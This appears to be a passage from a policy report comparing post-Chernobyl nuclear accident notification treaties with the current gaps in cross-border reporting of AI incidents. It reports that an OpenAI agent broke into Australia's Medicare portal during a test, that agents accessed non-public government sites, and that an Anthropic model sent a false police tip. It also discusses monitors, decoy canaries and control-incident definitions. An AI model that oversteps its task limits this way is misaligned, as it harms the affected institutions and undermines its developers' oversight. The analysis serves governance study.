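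Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and had drafted two treaties by 15 August, as the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident could take effect as early as 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states.

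The drafters could start from the 1984 guidelines. Governments also had a selfish reason to hurry, because they wanted to save nuclear power. The Italian expert said his government would find it difficult to keep developing nuclear energy without public support.

### Which accidents a state must report

The text of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets three conditions in Article 1. A state must notify others if:

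1. the accident involves a listed facility or activity under its jurisdiction or control, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or the transport of nuclear fuel;
2. radioactive material has escaped or is likely to;
3. the material has crossed or may cross a border, and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

The Convention gives no figure for "significance", so in practice the state that had the accident decides whether it has to tell anyone. The Italian expert refused to join the consensus for this reason. He thought the duty should apply until it was clear that an accident would *not* affect other countries. The Netherlands wanted states to voluntarily report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the site. Outsiders could have checked compliance with this rule much more easily, because evacuations are hard to hide, but the conference put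 off all such proposals.

Article 1 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes military reactors but not nuclear weapons. As a compromise, Article 3 says that states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The American expert said that until the day before the compromise, his instructions were to oppose even an implicit reference to activities associated with nuclear weapons. Sweden accepted the compromise with great reluctance. All five recognised nuclear powers promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour, though France added that, in its view, a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that would endanger its national security.

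### After the first call

Most of the other articles deal with what happens once a state has decided to give notice:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 2 | The state tells the IAEA and the states that may be affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where, then promptly sends further data |
| 4 | The IAEA passes the notice on to its members, to other affected states and to international organisations |
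| 5 | The data cover the facility, the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, measurements and protective measures, with regular updates |
| 6 | The state answers affected states' questions as far as is reasonably practicable |
| 7 | Every party has a contact point that others can reach at any time |
| 8 | On request, the IAEA studies radiation monitoring for a party without nuclear activities that borders a nuclear state outside the treaty |
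| 11 | Unsettled disputes go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, unless a state has opted out |

Article 5 sensibly requires only the data "then available" and allows an "assumed" cause, so a state can't postpone its warning until it has finished an investigation. But it also lets a state provide information in confidence, which may keep that information from the public. No article provides for penalties.

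The Convention now has about 127 parties. North Korea, which has reactors, signed in 1986 but had not ratified by 2021.

### Asking for help

Three days after the explosion, an official from the Soviet embassy in Bonn arrived without an appointment at the office of West Germany's nuclear industry association and asked whether anyone could advise his country on putting out a graphite fire. The companion treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, sets a procedure for such requests. A state that needs help can ask any other party, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident happened in another country. The other party must promptly say whether it can help, but it doesn't have to help. States tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could offer, and the state receiving help directs the work on its own territory. The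 treaty also covers payment and the helpers' immunity.

Under both treaties, the IAEA keeps the list of contact points, forwards warnings and matches requests for help with offers. It has no authority to enter a power station to check its safety unless invited. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) for the September conference reaffirmed that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear facilities.

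### Peer review without inspectors

Governments went slightly further in 1994 with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civilian nuclear power stations on land. It sets general duties, such as having an independent regulator and emergency plans. Every three years or so, each party writes a report on how it meets these duties. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a closed meeting. The treaty has no inspections or penalties, so a government that performs badly risks only embarrassment in front of its peers.

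According to the IAEA's text, this treaty could not take effect until 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with a reactor that had already run. This prevented it from starting as an agreement among countries with nothing to regulate. A treaty on frontier AI would need a similar rule, though the required number of developer states would be tiny because there are so few.

Japan's record shows how weak peer pressure can be. The Convention requires an effective separation between the regulator and anyone who promotes nuclear energy. Japan joined in the 1990s and took part in the reviews, yet at the time of the Fukushima disaster its regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan separated the two in 2012.

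### Three later tests

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan informed the IAEA that day of the alert at the plant. Three reactors melted down, and on 12 April Japan raised its rating of the accident from 5 to 7, the highest level on the international scale.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the first warning worked, but later information sharing was patchy. Japan gave American forces its computer forecasts of the radiation's spread on 14 March, nine days before it published them for people living in the radiation's path. In early April the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that nobody had warned it. Ten days after the disaster, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, told his board that the emergency system "reflects the realities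 of the 1980s", Diplomatic Courier reported.

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. The highest readings, in Romania, were about 0.18 becquerels per cubic metre of air, or roughly one atom decaying every six seconds. These levels were harmless, but the total release was large. A reactor accident would have released other substances too, so scientists suspected a plant that reprocesses used fuel. In 2019, Olivier Masson of France's nuclear safety institute and colleagues estimated the release at about 250 trillion becquerels and traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has such a plant at Mayak. Russia's state nuclear company denied there had been an accident, and no government has accepted responsibility.

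On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. The defence ministry said radiation was normal. Russia's weather service later reported that radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had briefly risen to between 4 and 16 times the usual level. Two days after the explosion, the nearest Russian stations in the network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. No notification under the Convention became public.

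Russia may not have breached the Convention in either case. Article 1 lists fuel plants, but Russia could argue that even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, the levels abroad were too low to have safety significance. At Nyonoksa, the state nuclear company spoke of an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. The list covers isotopes used to power space objects and for several civilian purposes, but apparently not for this one. American officials said the explosion involved a nuclear-powered missile, whose reactor would be on the list, but Russia could still deny any significant effect abroad.

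Japan had little to gain from silence because the world was watching. In the Russian cases, silence was possible and the Convention left room for it. The Convention seems to have done more to improve warnings from states already inclined to give them than to make secretive governments disclose accidents.

### What AI has and lacks

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared several disasters and looked at which ones led to international agreements. It thinks an agreement is more likely if the harm crosses borders, the cause is clear, solutions are ready, political interests align and a competent institution already exists. Nuclear power also had some practical features that made a duty to warn workable:

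| What helped in 1986 | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A visible disaster | A burning reactor and contaminated food in many countries | Intrusions, so far with modest damage |
| A measurable release | Radioactivity, which instruments detect in tiny amounts | No common unit of measurement |
| Independent detection | Monitoring stations abroad | Victims and researchers find some intrusions, but may not learn the cause |
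| Few facilities | About 390 working plants at fixed sites | Few leading developers, but any number of copies of open-weight models |
| State control | Governments ran or licensed the plants | Mostly private companies, under uneven supervision |
| An institution | The IAEA, with both blocs as members | Nothing comparable |

The most important difference between nuclear and AI accidents is how easily other countries can detect them and trace their source. Without Moscow's cooperation, Swedish scientists could tell from the mixture of radioactive substances that the Chernobyl fallout came from a power plant, and from the wind roughly where the plant was. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network also leaves traces, but they may lead only to a rented server in a third country. The hospital might not be able to tell whether the intruder was a person, a criminal's AI agent or an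 agent that had escaped from a laboratory.

The developer's own records can be much better evidence than a radioactive cloud. If the company logged every command its agent gave, investigators could reconstruct the incident to the second, which nobody could do for the ruthenium release. But the company holds those logs and can delete them, so a government that wants to know what its developers' systems do abroad would have to require the developers to keep such records and hand them over.

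The Chernobyl fallout took more than a day to reach Scandinavia, so a prompt warning could have given farmers there time to bring their cows indoors. An AI agent can move between continents in seconds, which leaves no time for such precautions. A warning may still help the next victim, or the first one if the agent is still inside its systems.

A state can report accidents at facilities it does not run. Fukushima's operator was a private company, and Japan could report the accident because the law required the company to tell the government. States could impose the same duty on a handful of AI developers, but hardly on everyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model.

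### Waiting for a disaster

Some experts conclude from Chernobyl that serious AI agreements will have to wait for a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. They point to the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new bank regulations and the Financial Stability Board. The United States and China now put national advantage first, and most other countries care more about getting access to AI than restricting it, but a disaster could change these priorities within weeks.

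Disasters may move governments to act, but they do not reliably lead to binding agreements. A 1957 explosion at Mayak contaminated a wide area but produced no treaty, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, led to reforms at home but no treaty, since hardly any harm crossed a border. Fukushima received the same rating as Chernobyl on the international severity scale, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make owners upgrade old reactors, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

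Covid-19 is perhaps the most worrying precedent for AI. Governments disagreed about whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory, and this made cooperation between the United States and China harder. The pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States stayed out of it. After an AI disaster, people might argue for just as long about whether to blame the model, its user or an attacker.

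States have also made treaties before anything went badly wrong. They agreed on peaceful use of Antarctica in 1959 and on rules for outer space in 1967. Governments signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. The discovery then helped produce binding limits in 1987 on the chemicals responsible. The Option Space stresses that even this shock worked because institutions and substitutes for the chemicals already existed.

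Another problem with relying on a disaster is that nobody can choose its size. A small one may change nothing, and a worldwide loss of control might leave nobody able to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues, who don't want a crisis either, recommend drafting treaty texts and setting up expert contacts now, so that governments can use them quickly if one comes. The nuclear guidelines of 1984 served much the same purpose, although nobody could have known then how soon governments would need them.

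Even having a draft does not guarantee a quick treaty. According to the IAEA's record, a delegate at the September 1986 conference suggested that the two nuclear conventions could serve as a model for the chemical industry. Five weeks later, the Sandoz warehouse fire poisoned the Rhine. Even so, European governments did not adopt a treaty on industrial accidents until 1992, and it took effect only in 2000.

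## Reporting AI incidents to the states they affect

No treaty requires governments to warn each other of AI incidents, as the one adopted after Chernobyl does for nuclear accidents, so whether a country hears about an AI incident depends mostly on the company responsible. The best-documented example is the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. The warning took nearly three months to arrive and came from OpenAI, not the US government.

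### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test. It ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up aggregate statistics. When it couldn't get certain information there, it hacked into the portal, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

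The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The government objected at least as much to how the warning reached it:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
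| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the country's digital intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
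| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The email arrived 83 days after the break-in, or 84 counting from 18 June, the date in California. OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. It said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

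Information Age mentions no American agency in its account of how the news got from OpenAI to the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the US government passed on a warning, or that anyone expected it to.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He said the company had learned to warn people even when it has only partial information. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

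A rapid government review followed. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that on 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release the findings. The third recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no duty and sets no start date, so some headlines overstated it, such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Albanese did say that national standards due by the end of the year would require a proper way of notifying the government. The police have not opened an investigation, because nobody has formally reported a crime.

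### Finding and classifying an incident

A company can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it searched billions of old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search and had informed over 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the Australian government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

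Most reporting deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. Such a deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare delay, and it may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic. One of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all the delay came before detection. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor for incidents.

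*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the US guidance issued by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, covers monitoring but is voluntary. It advises developers to watch for unexpected activity and check that nobody can tamper with the monitors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that developers can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it shouldn't be.

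These methods don't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because the developer has no records to search. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) concludes that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. Such reporting would rely on victims and outside researchers, who will often see the damage without knowing its cause.

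When a company discovers an event, it has to classify it. The American agencies say a *control incident* occurs when an agent breaks the limits of its task without being told to, even if those limits were only implicit and nobody outside the company is affected. A *control near-miss* is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The Medicare breach fits the definition of a control incident quite well, since nobody had told the agent to break in and a request for statistics implicitly excludes hacking.

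The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions or a deliberately planted fault. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls "uninstructed" the critical qualifier. The distinction is useful to engineers, who need to know whether the agent or an intruder caused the problem, but it makes no difference to a hospital in Nairobi whose computers have stopped working. A rule for warning other countries should therefore depend on what the agent did to them, and who instructed it can be determined later.

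### Reporting to the home government

Several laws and practices cover the next step, in which the company tells the authorities where it is based or sells its models:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
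| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | New York State |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| American guidance | A control incident or near-miss | Voluntary | NIST and the NSA |
| White House task force | A security incident | Immediately | Federal officials |

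Neither California's law nor the EU's would clearly have required a company to report the Medicare breach, even if it had happened in California or the EU. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that both laws usually require a report only if an incident causes harm. California's law covers incidents that kill or badly injure over 50 people, or that damage property worth more than $1 billion, so a breach that harms 10,000 people less severely could fall below both thresholds. One category requires no harm, but it applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, and the Medicare agent got around Australia's controls.

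The EU's definition covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues object that companies can't easily tell from their data whether a rights violation has occurred. Developers may follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

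At the federal level in the United States, companies still decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta. Bills that would require reports have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord with the leading companies sets no deadlines, according to Delo. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded reports but set no penalties, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The force later warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process.

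In the visa case, the US government was both the home government and the victim, so one message was enough. When the victim is abroad, someone has to send it a separate message.

### The gap at the border

None of these rules requires the home government to report an incident to the other states it affects. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU may share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with it. The reports that the White House task force wants go to federal officials, who have no published instructions to forward them.

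The American guidance does better on paper, because one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. It also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, still thinks the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh on the agencies, which wrote it mainly for companies that train and test agents. But the coordination practice is voluntary. It gives a foreign hospital no right to a warning and doesn't commit the US government to anything.

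If an American official learned that an AI agent had found a way into a Kenyan hospital's computer systems, no AI law would require the official to tell Kenya. The duty of prevention might, and so might the principle behind Albania's duty to warn ships about the mines in the Corfu Channel. But neither specifies which official must notify whom, or how soon.

For now, companies warn affected states when they choose to. A company has the technical details and doesn't have to wait for diplomats, but the Medicare case shows how a direct warning can go wrong. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public, and the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then marked the incident as low impact, which was accurate for the portal's data but didn't reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the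 email was sent, and the intelligence agency's call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was set for 22 September, 12 days after the email.

Some of that delay was Australia's own fault. An affected state needs an office that is staffed at all hours and knows whom to tell. But the state can't investigate properly without the developer's records. Services Australia spent days checking its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI said it had. The developer's home state can help by requiring companies to keep complete logs and answer questions from affected governments. Australia's planned regulator could make similar demands of OpenAI, which does business there, but Malawi would need American help.

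### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have at least agreed that governments should warn each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their very short September announcements. The United States promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China made the same promise with "AI" in place of "SI". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but neither announcement defines an incident, so one side could later argue that an incident doesn't count because the model involved isn't superintelligent.

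The channel between the US and China is meant to stop serious AI incidents from escalating, and is separate from the two countries' broader dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("The US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents") found no start date for the channel, no list of incidents that would justify using it, and no agreement on what information to send.

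Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two countries would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a breach like the Medicare one happened in China, it would require a call under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's.

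The United States and the Soviet Union made a more specific agreement in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement was also narrow, but officers on both sides could tell when it applied.

Triolo also said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The American rules are weak, as the Medicare case shows, and China still divides supervision among several agencies.

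The two governments planned further talks by November. Around 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the talks had not taken place and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the talks took place before the end of the month.

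Nothing in the published terms of the US-China channel helps other countries. If an American AI agent broke into a Kenyan hospital, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to use the channel, and Kenya would have no access to it. If a Chinese agent attacked hospitals in both Kenya and California, Beijing might warn Washington but not Nairobi. The two governments could fix this quite easily by promising to pass on any warning that concerns a third country. This would serve their own interests, because an agent that spreads through Kenyan networks could come back to theirs.

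### Eight criteria for raising an alarm

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding which incidents deserve an international response. It has eight criteria, applied in order, and three possible results. *Escalate* means the incident requires international coordination, *alert* means countries should share information or offer support, and *discard* means no international response is needed.

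The Medicare breach was not among their examples. Applying the criteria to what OpenAI knew in August gives roughly this result:

| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for instance because it is military? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Debatable |
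| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Probably, given Hugging Face |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | No |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Hardly |
| 7. Irreversibility | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that threatens other systems or countries? | Yes |

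The result depends on the third criterion, loss of control. If an agent that hacks a foreign government against its developer's wishes counts as a loss of control, the result is *escalate*. If losing control means that the developer can no longer stop the agent, the result is *alert*, because OpenAI apparently could have stopped this one at any time had it been watching. The second reading seems better, because the first would make every unauthorised action an international emergency, whatever its effects. Either result would have meant telling Australia in August.

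Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten cases and classified five as *escalate*, two as *alert* and three as *discard*. It worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored spying operation that used it, but less well for harm that builds up gradually. At the peak of the Grok deepfake scandal, the chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, below the required 4, so the case was escalated only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess all the images together. Current AI laws treat each incident separately. EU rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

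Some harm has no distinct beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting this as an incident would produce constant alerts, but nobody would be warned if it were left out. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate or severity of such harm, much as banks track their losses from fraud.

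They chose the ten cases and applied the framework themselves, so their test doesn't show whether officials in Washington and Nairobi would reach the same answers. It also doesn't measure how many harmless events the criteria would flag. One of the cases they discarded concerned military targeting, which they excluded because the framework leaves existing military exemptions in place. People in the country under attack might object to that exclusion.

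### Triggers and deadlines from older rules

In an emergency, Article 17 of the International Law Commission's articles on prevention requires the state of origin to notify a state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" it has, and to provide all available relevant information. Like the nuclear convention of 1986, the article doesn't let a state wait until it has finished investigating. A government that followed OpenAI's example and spent a month validating the facts would find the delay hard to defend under Article 17.

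Article 17 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. Reading files on a statistics portal causes no physical harm, and by the time OpenAI discovered the breach, it was hardly an emergency. The article also sets no deadline in hours and doesn't define "emergency".

The International Health Regulations are more precise. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS epidemic, and nearly every country is bound by them. They work in four steps:

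1. The state assesses reports of urgent events within 48 hours.
2. It must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a few diseases, such as smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza, even if there is only one case.
3. For other events it asks whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these is yes, it must notify the WHO.
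4. It has 24 hours after the assessment to do so, through an office that the WHO can reach at any time.

For AI, the automatic list might include the theft of frontier model weights and an agent its developer can't stop. Gomez and colleagues based their third criterion on the health regulations for this reason. A company can see that someone has copied its weights but not what the thieves do with them, so it makes no sense to wait for proof of harm before reporting the theft.

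The Medicare breach would be reportable under the two-out-of-four rule. Its impact wasn't serious, but the breach was unexpected, and the same behaviour had already affected organisations in other countries. Suppose OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within 24 hours, and the government then had 48 hours to assess the breach and another 24 to notify Australia. If the first deadline had run from 12 August, Australia would have been warned by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it was.

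Even four days may be too long if an agent is still active. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, the company should immediately warn the affected organisation directly, without waiting for the governments.

When a state doesn't report an outbreak, the health regulations also let the WHO use reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. In December 2019, WHO staff learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. The WHO asked China about them on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the deadline. China faced no penalty, but other countries didn't have to wait for it to volunteer a report.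 A similar rule for AI would let a Kenyan hospital or an independent researcher start the process, but it would require a trusted organisation to receive the reports, which AI doesn't yet have.

### False alarms, blame, attackers and spies

A government that received every suspicious log entry from every developer would soon stop reading them. Suppose companies flag 1,000 suspicious runs a year, and 50 are real intrusions abroad. If they forwarded every flag, governments would receive 19 false alarms for every real intrusion. If a quick check removed 90 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real intrusions, governments would receive 95 false alarms and 45 reports of real intrusions, or about two to one. That seems manageable, but five real intrusions would go unreported. For dangers on the automatic list, it is therefore better to send the warning before checking it and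 correct it later if necessary.

Companies may also fear blame. Hoefer points out that a candid report detailing what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Governments have started to respond. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, and the White House task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Aviation has long investigated near misses without assigning blame.

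However, one government's leniency doesn't bind another. If American agencies promise not to punish OpenAI, Australia can still prosecute it. Countries would have to recognise each other's protections, and an affected state might reasonably agree only if the protection is limited to fines for promptly reported accidents and leaves its citizens free to sue. It should also be clear that sending a warning isn't an admission that the government broke the law, since otherwise its lawyers will want to approve every word first.

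A public warning may also help attackers. The Medicare portal stayed online until 15 September, so an announcement on the 10th could have shown hackers a way in. As with test results, the affected organisation should be told first, and the public should be told once the repair is done. But victims can also abuse secrecy to avoid embarrassment. An official at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without "mutual agreement". Setting a publication date that either side could postpone only for a stated security reason would make it harder to hide an incident permanently.

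The objection about spying is harder to answer. A report can reveal what a model can do, what the reporting state can detect and where the victim's systems are weak. This matters most between rivals. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, later said China naturally views American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

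Smaller countries also have reason to worry. Under the October guidance, companies are to share details of control incidents with the NSA, which is both an intelligence and a security agency. If an AI agent finds a security flaw in a foreign ministry's network, US intelligence could learn about it before the ministry does.

Limiting reports to what the affected organisation needs to protect itself would help. It needs to know which system the agent entered, when, by what route, what it did there and whether it still has access, but not how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's email to Services Australia covered most of the necessary details in a few sentences without revealing anything valuable about the model. The home government could also require companies to warn the victim before, or at the same time as, they inform any intelligence agency. Other countries would struggle to check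 compliance, but they could at least compare the date of the warning with the date in the company's logs.

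## Compensation, enforcement and proposals for a treaty

When a state breaks its duty to require tests or pass on a warning, international law obliges it to put things right. The Articles on State Responsibility require the following:

- *Cessation.* The state must end a breach that is still going on. A government that unlawfully let developers skip safety tests would have to start requiring them.
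- *Assurances.* If the circumstances call for it, the state must also promise that the breach won't happen again.
- *Reparation.* The state must make good the injury that its breach caused, by restoring what the victim lost or paying for it. If neither is enough, it owes an acknowledgement or apology.

If the state refuses, the injured state may take *countermeasures*, which means suspending an obligation it owes the other state until that state complies. If the United States owed Kenya compensation for a disabled hospital and refused to pay, Kenya could perhaps suspend a customs agreement between them. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Kenya would normally first have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

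Countermeasures are risky for a country like Kenya. It would need to show that the US government had failed to supervise the developer, since the company's act alone isn't a breach by the United States. If Kenya blamed the wrong country because the traces led to a rented server there, its countermeasures would be unlawful. Kenya also depends on American trade far more than the United States depends on Kenyan trade. Kenya could more safely bar the company's models from its hospitals, which would normally be lawful even without a breach.

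### What injured states have received

States have seldom paid for transboundary harm, and when they have, it was usually much less than the victim asked for:

| Case | What happened | Claim | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* (1938) | Fumes from Canada damaged land in Washington | About $2.1 million with interest, for damage from 1932 | $78,000, on top of $350,000 for earlier damage |
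| Cosmos 954 (1981) | A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada | C$6.04 million | C$3 million |
| *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2018) | Nicaragua dug channels on Costa Rican territory | About $6.7 million | $378,890.59 |

In 1978, Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing the satellite's debris, but it claimed only part of that sum. The Soviet Union paid half the claim in 1981 without admitting liability.

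In 2018, in a case from the same dispute as the road along the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $120,000 for damage to nature and about $236,000 for expenses such as monitoring the site. The court also held that a lack of precise evidence of the extent of damage doesn't rule out compensation, a principle it took from *Trail Smelter*. The principle would help a hospital that can't put an exact price on cancelled operations. The largest loss from an AI intrusion may often be the expense of finding out what the agent did, and the judgment suggests that a state can recover such expenses. But Nicaragua had trespassed on Costa Rica's land, so its breach was much clearer than careless supervision of a company would be.

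No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although several governments, including Britain's, reserved the right to do so. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the main treaties on nuclear liability and did not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Lawyers also disagreed about whether customary law required a state to pay without fault, and whether milk that governments had banned as a precaution counted as damage. Governments with their own reactors probably didn't want to set a precedent, and they needed Soviet cooperation to make the remaining plants safer. Countries that hope to build an AI industry, or that depend on American models, could have similar reasons not to bring claims.

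### Evidence, causation and a court

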